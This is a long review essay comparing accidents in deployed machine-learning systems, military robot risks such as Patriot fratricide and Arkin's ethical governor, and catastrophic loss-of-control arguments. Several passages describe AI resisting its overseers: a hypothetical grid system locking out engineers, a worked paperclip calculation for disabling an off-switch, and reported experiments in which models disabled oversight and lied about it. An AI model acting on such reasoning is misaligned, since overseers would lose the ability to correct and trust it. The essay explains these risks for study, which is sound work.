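# Accident risks in deployed machine-learning systems, compared with catastrophic and military robot scenarios

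## What counts as an accident, a weapon risk and a catastrophe

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from data or from trial and error, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. People fear three kinds of harm from such programs, and from robots and automatic machines more broadly: unintended damage by ordinary systems, killing by machines that armed forces build for that purpose, and the escape of very capable machines from human control. Researchers have shifted their attention among these concerns since the 1940s.

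*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the field's best-known accident, a hypothetical one involving a robot that cleans an office. If its designers reward it only for speed, the robot will knock over a vase on the shortest path to the next mess, because going around would take longer.

Weapon risks have already led to deaths. In the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, American batteries of the Patriot, a system that shoots down incoming missiles, fired on a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the army had trained its crews to trust the software.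 This design was sensible for a heavy missile attack, but over thirty days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It calls a system "misaligned" if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Such a system might give false information, conceal what it does or resist shutdown. Suppose, for example, that an electricity company hands its network to a system far more capable than existing ones, whose only objective is revenue. Blackouts follow in districts that pay little, and engineers try to correct the objective. A system that plans well enough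 would predict that the correction will lower future revenue, so it would do better on its current objective by locking the engineers out.

### The basic vocabulary

In supervised learning, a system trains on examples that people have labelled. Engineers show it thousands of photographs marked "cat" or "no cat", adjust it when its answer differs from the label, and then use it on photographs that nobody has marked. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions without being shown the correct ones, and training adjusts it towards actions that earn more reward. The reward is a number that the designer's code returns after an action. The cleaning robot might gain ten points for each mess it removes and lose one for each second it takes. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, such as "if a mess is in view, take the shortest path to it".

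The objective is the formal quantity that training maximizes or minimizes. For the photographs, it could be the number of wrong labels. For the robot, it is a policy's expected total reward over a job of T steps, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r₁ is the reward after the first step and E is the average over all possible outcomes.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points minus one for each second it takes. The straight path, which breaks a vase, takes eight seconds and earns 2 points. The detour takes nine seconds and earns 1, so training favours breaking the vase. If the designer subtracts five points for breaking a vase, the straight path earns −3 and training favours the detour. But this penalty covers only vases. Amodei and colleagues point out that the same robot could short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and that a designer may not be able to list every disruption in advance.

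A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of social media. Platforms want to entertain their users and earn money, and their algorithms use engagement as a proxy when choosing what to recommend. Conspiracy theories and hate speech engage many people, so the algorithms promote them until the company adds a patch. Even a simple instruction can differ from the real aim. For a program that identifies photos of cats, Arnold and Toner suggest the rule "minimize the number of photos incorrectly labeled as 'cat'". A program that never answers "cat" satisfies this rule perfectly.

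### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise from poor design of a real-world AI system. The designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built and deployed for it (put into real use, outside the laboratory) produced harmful and unexpected results. They sort accidents by where things went wrong, and their five research problems follow from this. The designer may have written the wrong objective, as with the vase. If the objective is right, it may be impractical to check often, so the system extrapolates badly from a few checks, or the system may learn badly because the data were poor or the model was too simple.

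This definition sets no upper limit on the damage. The paper treats a superintelligent machine with a badly specified objective as an extreme case of an accident, but criticizes such scenarios for drawing researchers into speculation when the problem already appears in ordinary systems.

Misuse is using an AI system to cause harm intentionally. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of deepfakes (realistic but synthetic video or audio) used in political disruption or automated phishing. Their typical accident is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. They argue that dividing risks into misuse and accidents leaves out a great deal, because both terms direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person abused the technology or a system malfunctioned.

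Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk to the categories of accident and misuse. Structural risk is harm that arises because a technology changes the situation in which people decide. Their example is the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to start the First World War and widen it. Historians still argue over that reading. If it is right, the trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them, yet they contributed to a disaster. Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the categories by whose behaviour would have to change to reduce the danger. For misuse it is a malicious person's, and for an accident it is an engineer's. A risk is structural if changing any one person's behaviour would leave the danger about as large as before.

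An investigation can change how an event looks under this test. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death was still an accident, since nobody wanted it, but better image recognition would not have removed its cause.

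To some people, the word "accident" also implies that nobody is to blame. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, started an argument about this. One commenter read it as saying that much of the danger to humanity's survival could come from negligence, which is unintended and would therefore fall somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah's usage fits the 2016 definition better, because that definition already traces accidents to poor design, and people can be responsible for preventing harm they didn't intend.

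### Four points of comparison

| | Accidents in deployed systems | Weapon risks | Catastrophic scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone intend harm? | No | Yes, towards an enemy; no, towards a mistaken target | Not necessarily |
| How large is the harm? | From a broken vase to many deaths across many users | Often a single engagement, with a possibility of escalation | A society, or humanity |
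| What evidence exists? | Incident records and experiments | Military inquiries, partly secret | Argument, expert judgement and experiments; a few related incidents |
| Who studies it? | Machine-learning researchers, reliability engineers | Human-factors specialists, students of security and ethics | AI safety researchers, philosophers, forecasters |

A Patriot crew intends to destroy something, so whether a strike is an accident depends on whether it hit the intended target. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats intent as only one dimension of risk and adds competence. A system can fail at something people want, as the Patriot did when it failed to tell friend from foe, or succeed at something they do not want, as the cleaning robot did by being fast.

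Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) in effect splits the old accident category in two. It calls harm a mistake when the system causes it without realising, and misalignment when the system takes actions that it "knows" its developer did not intend. The paper separates the two because protecting against a system that works against its developers differs from protecting against an error. Applying the distinction requires establishing what a system "knows", which is much harder to tell from an incident report than whether the designers meant well.

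*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, judges the size of a potential harm by its reach, its duration and whether people can reverse it. That is more useful than counting deaths on one day. For example, Arnold and Toner describe a hypothetical skin-cancer app whose makers trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe. It misses cancers on dark skin, and after a few years public health researchers find thousands of additional late diagnoses among Black patients and hundreds of deaths, none of which would have made the news on its own.

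These risks differ most in the evidence for them. The World Internet Conference uses evaluations to find out what a model can do and incident records to document harm that has occurred, but it has to rely on expert judgement for long-term and extreme risks. It finds that catastrophic risks have had limited real-world exposure and that the evidence for them comes mainly from evaluations and experts, although it adds that actual harms are emerging. There are many records of everyday harms. The OECD's monitor, which collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards, has about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. These figures include fraud and other misuse as well as accidents, and software sorts the reports. The World Internet Conference also warns that a rise in records is not the same as a rise in incidents.

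Military cases are fewer and less public. The Defense Science Board published a short summary and kept its full report classified. Even agreed facts can yield very different rates. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the Patriot's fratricide rate, meaning fire on its own side, at 18% of engagements, or two wrong firings out of 11. Measured against 41,000 coalition flights, the same two firings are about one in 20,000. The army's commanders had reason to find the 18% unacceptable, because it measures how often the system was wrong when it fired. The lower rate measures the risk to a pilot on an average flight. Recent cases can also stay unclear for some time. After friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported two rival accounts within days, one blaming a Patriot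 battery and the other a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited mostly laboratory evidence on loss of control. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so. The report added that models usually fail at such behaviour or get caught, and that experts disagree widely about the risk. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that the necessary capabilities will never arise. By November, the World Internet Conference could cite incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which models under test crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems. Those incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control, but they happened outside the laboratory, so the evidence is no longer limited to arguments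 and staged tests.

Each worry also has its own specialists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that people concerned with misuse look to fields such as biotechnology, which have long handled knowledge that can be used for good or harm, while people concerned with accidents look to machine-learning scientists and engineers. They argued that structural risk needs historians and social scientists, who had mostly been slow to take an interest. After the Patriot shootings, an American general asked for a study of human performance, a subject in which few machine-learning researchers have any training. These groups also use terms differently. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended behaviour to safety and deliberate attack to security, but it uses "misuse" in both categories, even for a person who trusts a chatbot's wrong medical advice, which is an accident under the definitions above.

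### Where the categories cross

"Accident" refers to how the harm came about, "weapon" to what the machine is for, and "catastrophe" to how much damage results, so one event can fit all three terms.

The Patriot shootings were weapon accidents, but the AI Incident Database also lists the loss of the Tornado, as *Incident 444*, among failures of civilian software. Volunteers and journalists assemble these records, and the entry wrongly names the U.S. Air Force as the operator instead of the Army, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) correctly identifies. The Patriot was not an autonomous weapon in the strict sense, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, because a crew still acted on the system's recommendation. How much the crew's presence mattered is debatable. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* judges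 that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss, though other systems might have prevented it had they worked. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit. CNAS describes a complex mix of human and machine failures, and the Defense Science Board thought the data were often too limited to determine exact causes.

Arnold and Toner describe a fictional weapon accident that leads to catastrophe. An American missile-defence system scans for launches and fires interceptors by itself, because seconds matter. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare on the horizon, which the software mistakes for a series of missile launches, and it fires the interceptors. Chinese radar detects them, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike. No one in the story wants a war, and the original fault is an ordinary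 one in which the system met conditions unlike those it had learned from.

A catastrophe can also happen without an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a nuclear crisis in which AI has made it easier to track missiles and submarines that were once safe from attack. A government that fears losing its deterrent has a reason to strike early, and the war that follows need not involve any autonomous system. Loss of control could also be deliberate, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers people who might direct a system to undermine human control out of malice or conviction.

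### What research attention measures

Papers, research agendas, funding and institutions all show attention to these risks. In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed billions of dollars in announced government funding for AI, dozens of hearings and nearly 20 national plans, many of which included some work on risk. Two years later, Arnold and Toner still called safety research underfunded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts loss-of-control assessment under its own heading, alongside system evaluations and the study of downstream impacts. In July 2026, according to the World Internet Conference, 29 countries signed the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization.

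The attention a risk receives does not measure its size. Researchers publish on what they can study. Amodei and colleagues said they had chosen problems "ready for experimentation today", which is a good reason to work on them but doesn't show that they are the most dangerous. Funders and governments respond to alarm, rivalry and one another. A lack of attention is equally hard to interpret. The World Internet Conference calls military uses an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them as outside its research focus, so its comparison of evidence and severity has no row for weapons.

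## 1942 to 2009: rules for harmless robots and fears of runaway machines

The best-known proposal for keeping robots harmless comes from fiction. In 1940 the writer Isaac Asimov and his editor, John W. Campbell, drew up three laws, which first appeared in print in Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". A robot may not injure people or let them come to harm by doing nothing; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, reports that Asimov had tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators and wanted to write about machines that engineers had designed. Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his interest in robots to Asimov's *I, Robot*.

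### Why the laws fail as a specification

Clarke, an information-technology consultant, read the stories as tests of a design and found that the problems begin with ambiguous wording. In one story, a robot is told to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". Because the robot is much stronger than a person, it bends the bar and ruins the control mechanism of an experiment. "Harm" is harder to define than "firmly". In another story, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth.

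A robot may also harm someone because it lacks the facts. In one story, a robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot serves it. The drinker dies, although neither robot knew it was harming anyone. A character complains that roboticists have left the words "to its knowledge" out of the first law. With those words included, the law protects people only as well as the robot understands its situation.

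The laws can also conflict. In "Runaround", a robot has a weak order to approach a danger and a strong drive to protect itself. The drive grows as the robot gets closer until it cancels the order, and the robot circles the danger at that distance. A programmer could break such a tie with a random choice, as Asimov's later robots do. Trade-offs between people are harder to resolve, because the first law gives no way to compare a likely small injury with an unlikely death, and nearly every useful action carries some risk to somebody.

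In 1985 Asimov added a law that put humanity above any individual. Clarke listed other laws that the stories assume without stating, such as a ban on building robots that do not follow the laws, and each addition brought new terms to define. He concluded that nobody can reliably constrain robots by devising and applying a set of rules. His evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because Asimov needed conflicts for his plots, was relieved that the laws kept providing them, and so had good reason to write about failures.

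Asimov's stories show that his three laws are useless as an engineering specification. Engineers must be able to test whether a finished machine meets its specification, and the laws require robots to recognize people, which they could not do reliably outside controlled settings as late as 2009. Product liability law also holds the manufacturer or owner responsible for what a robot does, while Asimov's laws place the whole duty on the robot.

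### A planner that avoids harm

Narrower rules might still work for a machine with a limited set of actions. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried two such rules, written in formal logic, with ordinary accidents in mind. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable papers without first copying them to tape. Both are side effects, meaning damage to something that the objective does not mention.

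Weld and Etzioni's agent uses classical planning. It starts with a list of facts about the world, a goal, and a description of each action and its effects. It then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from those facts to the goal, and it accepts any such plan that breaks no rule. Weld and Etzioni chose this over a utility function, which would score every state of the world and give harmful states low scores, because finding the best plan can mean examining every plan.

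The rule `dont-disturb` protects a condition that the agent must never make false. To protect files that have no backup, the user writes:

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

Here f is any item and ∨ means "or". The condition holds if the item is on tape or still exists as a file, so the agent breaks the rule only by deleting something that has no copy on tape.

The formal definition compares the world during the plan with the world at the start. Let W₀ be the facts at the start, Wⱼ the facts after the plan's j-th action, C the protected condition, and θ a choice of particular items for its variables, such as f = paper.tex. A plan of n actions satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n:

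if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the facts on the left guarantee the statement on the right. Whatever was true at the start must therefore be true after every step, but the agent need not fix what was already wrong. For example, if a rule protects a user's files from outside readers and one file is already readable, the agent may leave it readable but may not expose any others.

This exemption also keeps the rules from contradicting each other. An agent cannot obey both a rule that every file must be open and a rule that every file must be closed, but it can obey rules against closing open files and against opening closed ones by leaving each file as it is.

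Before adding an action, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each protected condition and computes when the effect would make the condition false. For example, if the condition is "P or Q" and the action makes P false, the condition fails only if Q is also false, so the test returns "not Q". If no conflict is possible, the planner adds the action. Otherwise it must use one of four repairs.

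| Repair | What the planner does | Deleting `paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Adds the action, because its effect was already true at the start | Not available: the paper existed at the start |
| Confront | Adds the action, and prevents the circumstance in which it would have the harmful effect | Not available: deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | Adds the action, and makes another fact true that keeps the condition satisfied | Available: copy the paper to tape first |
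| Refuse | Drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal | Available: free the space some other way |

Disavowal lets an agent delete its own scratch files, because they did not exist at the start. Confrontation would suit a command that moves a file into a folder and overwrites any file of the same name. The planner can use the command if it makes sure the folder has no file of that name when the command runs.

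In the disk example, deleting `paper.tex` makes "`paper.tex` is a file" false. The protected condition then depends on the tape copy alone, so the test returns "`paper.tex` is not on tape". The planner can make that statement false by archiving the paper first. If the machine has no tape drive, the planner has to find space elsewhere. If every way of freeing enough space would destroy unarchived papers, the agent should refuse the order, because protection outranks obedience, as in Asimov's laws.

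Each test takes little computation. The number of comparisons grows with the number of effects times the number of basic statements in the rule, so an action with five effects and a rule with 20 statements need about 100. The search can still take much longer than before, because safe plans may be harder to find, and in some cases it may never end.

The second rule, `restore`, is for temporary mess. An agent under the rule `restore(compressed(f))` may unpack old mail files to look for a message, but should pack them again afterwards. If G is the goal and Wₙ is the world after the last action, the condition is:

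if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The last part, in which ¬ means "not", allows a change when the goal itself requires it. The planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal and then adds clean-up steps, giving up on any that prove impossible. Because clean-up comes second, the planner may choose an action that leaves a permanent mess even when another action would reach the goal without one. Weld and Etzioni had not run into this problem in the cases they tried, where most actions were easy to reverse.

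They explicitly assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly the effects in its description. Outside a planning program, each assumption can fail in the disk example. The tape may be unreadable although the agent's records list a good copy. A colleague may revise the paper after the backup and before the deletion. The archive command may stop halfway. In each case the plan passes every test and the user still loses work, because the tests check the plan against the agent's model of the world, which is wrong.

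Someone also has to decide what to protect. A `dont-disturb` rule for vases would leave other objects unprotected, as would the cleaning robot's penalty for breaking vases, but a rule that protected every fact would forbid every useful action. Weld and Etzioni asked whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm, and called their paper a "call to arms".

They made less progress on the part of the first law that forbids harm through inaction. A program that asks whether the user really wants to delete everything applies this rule in a primitive way. An agent that applied it strictly might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

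### The argument for catastrophe

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already described how a machine could follow its instructions and ruin its owner. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) started from an existing program, IBM's checkers player, which used records of earlier games to adjust the weights it gave to factors such as lost pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but they could do so long after it had finished its task, too late to know when to switch it off.

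Wiener also warned that machines carry out instructions as literally as the magic in fairy tales grants wishes. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His military example is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games, since nobody can train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. He wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

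The bottle factory is an accident as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines the term, and the war machine has the same fault on the scale of a country. Either can do harm without being more intelligent than its owners, as long as it acts faster than they can respond and its objective leaves out something they care about.

Other writers' scenarios did depend on machines having superior intelligence. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the forum LessWrong, quotes Alan Turing's expectation in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), by the British statistician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity, and opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Because designing machines is an intellectual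 activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good thought that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. Vernor Vinge quoted the forecast in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

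Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, offered reasons in 2003 and 2008 why a clever machine would resist its makers. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) summarizes both. In Bostrom's scenario, a superintelligent system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and it blocks its overseers for the same reason that the revenue-maximizing electricity system would lock out its engineers. Omohundro argued more generally that, whatever a system's goal is, it can usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, improves itself, reasons well, keeps its present goal and acquires resources. He called these tendencies "drives", although nobody has to program them in and the system needs no feelings.

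A machine with a harmless goal could still have reason to protect itself. Suppose it makes 1,000 paperclips a day for 100 days, with a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off after day 50. Its expected output is 0.9 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 50,000 = 95,000 paperclips. If it can disable the switch by giving up one day of production, it will make 99,000, so a machine that maximizes paperclips will do it. The same calculation applies to vaccines or bottles, so the argument covers many goals. This is why the Singularity Institute, a research group that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, saw the danger in indifferent machines taking resources that people need to survive, and dismissed robot resentment as science fiction.

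### Where the argument needs more

If disabling the switch took ten days, the paperclip machine would expect only 90,000 paperclips and would do better to leave the switch alone. Omohundro's drives are therefore tendencies that other considerations can outweigh. A system also has to be able to find the plan and carry it out. In a 1970 text that lukeprog quotes, Good imagined a machine doing this by recommending its own operators, seeing that they are well paid, later replacing them with robots and having its critics ridiculed. The story suggests that switching off a machine is harder than it sounds, but Good assumes that people already trust the machine with appointments and policy.

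Even if each machine can design a better one, an intelligence explosion requires the gains to grow or the intervals between redesigns to shrink, and Good's definition guarantees neither. If the first redesign adds 10 points to a machine's ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If every redesign adds 10 points and takes a year, ability rises steadily. According to lukeprog, John von Neumann came close to stating the condition for an explosion in 1949, when he wrote of a critical level of complexity below which machines build only simpler machines and above which the process can become explosive. Where that level lies for intelligence is an empirical question.

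Bostrom also assumes that his machine is a maximizer, but an intelligent system may not be one. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously choose their actions to maximize anything. He adds that the assumption isn't arbitrary, because most modern machine learning trains systems to maximize or minimize some quantity. But it is unclear whether a generally intelligent system would have to behave this way.

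Giving a machine a limited goal, such as making one million paperclips and then shutting down safely, may not prevent harm. Bostrom argues that the machine could never be quite certain of its count, so it would turn the planet into equipment for recounting. This applies to a machine whose objective rewards every further gain in certainty, however small. Weld and Etzioni's planner would stop, because it searches for any plan that meets the goal rather than the best one, but the first acceptable plan it finds could include seizing resources unless a rule forbids that.

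Despite these objections, a system would still have a reason to resist correction if it pursued an incomplete objective, planned far ahead and could easily act on its plans. Nobody had tested such a system by 2009. The staged experiments in which language models disabled their oversight came much later.

### The 2009 panel

Good had hoped that people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on the subject, led by its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Oren Etzioni, the co-author of the planner, among the participants. After months of email and telephone discussion, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the hazards of gene splicing in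 1975 during a moratorium on their own research. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) saw no comparable urgency and noted that AI scientists found their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

One subgroup examined the pace of research and the fear of losing control. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and refocusing attention on "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Horvitz and Selman gave no probabilities in this interim report and did not identify which step of Good's argument the panel rejected. Some members thought researchers still needed to define "intelligence explosion" better, which makes the advice to reassure the public look premature.

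Despite this scepticism, the panel agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex systems would be valuable to minimize unexpected outcomes. This recommendation doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence. Checking a plan against a list of protected conditions before running it is a modest form of such verification, and it is as useful to someone worried about deleted files as to someone worried about runaway machines.

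A second subgroup, on shorter-term challenges, recommended work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and on smooth transfers of control between machine and human. It also discussed the misuse of AI methods by criminals and hostile governments. The panel knew of no such cases, but it could imagine malware that learned about its victims over long periods and then acted in secret, and it wanted defensive research to begin before any cases were known.

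The third subgroup dealt with ethics and law, including machines that imitate emotions and who is liable when an autonomous system does damage that nobody foresaw. No subgroup was devoted to accidents, which came up partly under verification and partly under liability. Weapons received even less attention. Horvitz and Selman mentioned targeting, alongside medical therapy, as a high-stakes decision that machines might one day make or advise on. Patriot crews in Iraq had already acted on a machine's targeting advice six years earlier, with fatal results.

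## 2003 to 2016: the ethics and the accidents of military robots

In the 2000s, armed forces paid for much of the research in robotics, perhaps most of it. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan raised demand for robots that dispose of roadside bombs and for remotely piloted armed drones such as the Predator and the Reaper. Robot ethics therefore became largely a debate about war, a subject the 2009 panel had barely discussed.

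The U.S. military also funded some of the research on ethics. With a grant from the Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote *Autonomous Military Robotics*, one of the first long studies of risk and ethics in the field. Their university, Cal Poly (2009), listed the study's subjects as just-war theory, legal responsibility, accidental deaths, proliferation and robot rights. The U.S. Army funded Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, to design an armed robot that would obey the laws of war. It also funded *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007), a survey of roboticists, policymakers, soldiers and the public about such machines. In a 2007 request for proposals, quoted in course slides from Tufts University, the army wrote that "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention should also be considered".

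### Arkin's ethical governor

In a chapter for UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin argues that a robot that attacks without human confirmation would still need a mission from a human commander. Between 2007 and 2009, Arkin and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor" for such a robot, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and blocks any lethal action that breaks a rule. Just Security, a site on law and policy, describes other parts of Arkin's design, including one that updates the rules after the robot has acted.

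Programmers first turn the laws of war into constraints. Each constraint is a record with a description in English, the law or order behind it, a flag that shows whether it is active, and a logical formula. The ban on attacking cultural property becomes:

`TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark`

If both statements are true, the robot may not fire. Other constraints are obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. These obligations come from the rules of engagement, which govern when troops use force on a particular mission.

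The governor then collects evidence. The robot's perception software labels each possible target, for example as a combatant or a noncombatant, and gives each label a certainty, λ. The mission's planners have set a threshold, τ, for each label, and the governor treats a target as identified only if λ reaches τ. It also records facts such as whether the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital.

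Let D mean that the robot has identified the target, F₁ to Fₘ that each of the active prohibitions applies, and O₁ to Oₖ that each of the active obligations applies. With ∧ for "and", the proposed attack passes if:

D ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₘ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₖ)

One prohibition is enough to stop the attack. If nothing forbids the attack but nothing requires it either, the robot also holds its fire.

An attack that passes still has to be proportionate. The governor starts with the most effective weapon on board and checks every release position from which that weapon could destroy the target. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, for example by damaging a hospital. For the rest, it estimates deaths and building damage from the weapon's blast radius and keeps the position with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is still too high for the target's importance, which is rated from 1 to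 5, the governor repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon qualifies, it blocks the attack.

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone whose other software always proposed to attack. In one trial, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, the drone found an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected a 500-pound bomb and a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

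The taxi example shows a weakness in the search. In the group's made-up figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians within a radius of 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. The missile might well have spared the taxi, but the governor never evaluated it, because it stops at the first weapon whose damage is acceptable. It minimizes harm for one weapon at a time and doesn't compare weapons. A designer could fix this easily, but would have to decide how many civilian lives a higher chance of success is worth.

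The governor also checks actions against the machine's own picture of the world, which is the main limitation of Weld and Etzioni's file-protecting planner. The simulator supplied the identities of the soldiers, the hospital and the taxi. Arkin's group called accurate identification in real combat a "major assumption" of the work.

### Could robots behave better than soldiers?

Arkin thought a robot could behave more ethically than a person, though he did not expect it to be perfect. Routledge, which publishes his 2009 book on the governor, describes robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity" as within reach. One of Arkin's reasons was that a robot has no need to protect itself. Soldiers who kill civilians often explain that they feared for their own lives, but designers can have a robot accept destruction before it risks shooting a civilian. Arkin admitted that nobody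 could guarantee that armies would build robots this way. He called his results "very preliminary" in the 2007 report that Schneier quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's crimes. He started from the principle that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for each wrongful death. The programmers are not responsible, he argued, if they warned the army about the machine's limits and it then made choices they could not predict. The commander is not responsible if the orders did not determine whom the machine attacked. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical, much as it is unethical to use child soldiers, who also act on their own without being fully responsible.

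Arkin's design addresses responsibility by requiring an operator to accept it for the mission before the robot can use lethal force. The system also reports possible violations to that operator. This ensures that someone is identified as responsible, but it doesn't fully answer Sparrow, who asked whether blaming that person would be fair when the machine's choice was unpredictable. Sparrow's argument is strongest for machines that learn and change in the field, whereas the governor's rules are fixed and open to inspection. An officer who knows that such a machine identifies people badly and still sends it into a crowded city is as reckless as one who shells the city.

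Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, disputed the assumption about identification, arguing that sensors could not reliably separate civilians from combatants and that programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code. The law largely defines civilians as people who are not combatants, and soldiers apply it with common sense about what other people intend. The governor depends on such judgement in several places. For example, it reclassifies enemies as noncombatants when they have surrendered or been wounded, but only if the perception software recognizes the surrender.

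Arkin replied that better sensors would eventually make identification possible, and that an uncertain robot could hold its fire and look again. How well this works depends on the certainty threshold, λ. If the threshold is 0.95 and the certainty figures are accurate, the robot misidentifies one in 20 of the targets that only just reach it. The figures may also be badly wrong. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) cites experiments in which image-recognition programs were more than 99.6% confident that patterns resembling static were animals or other objects.

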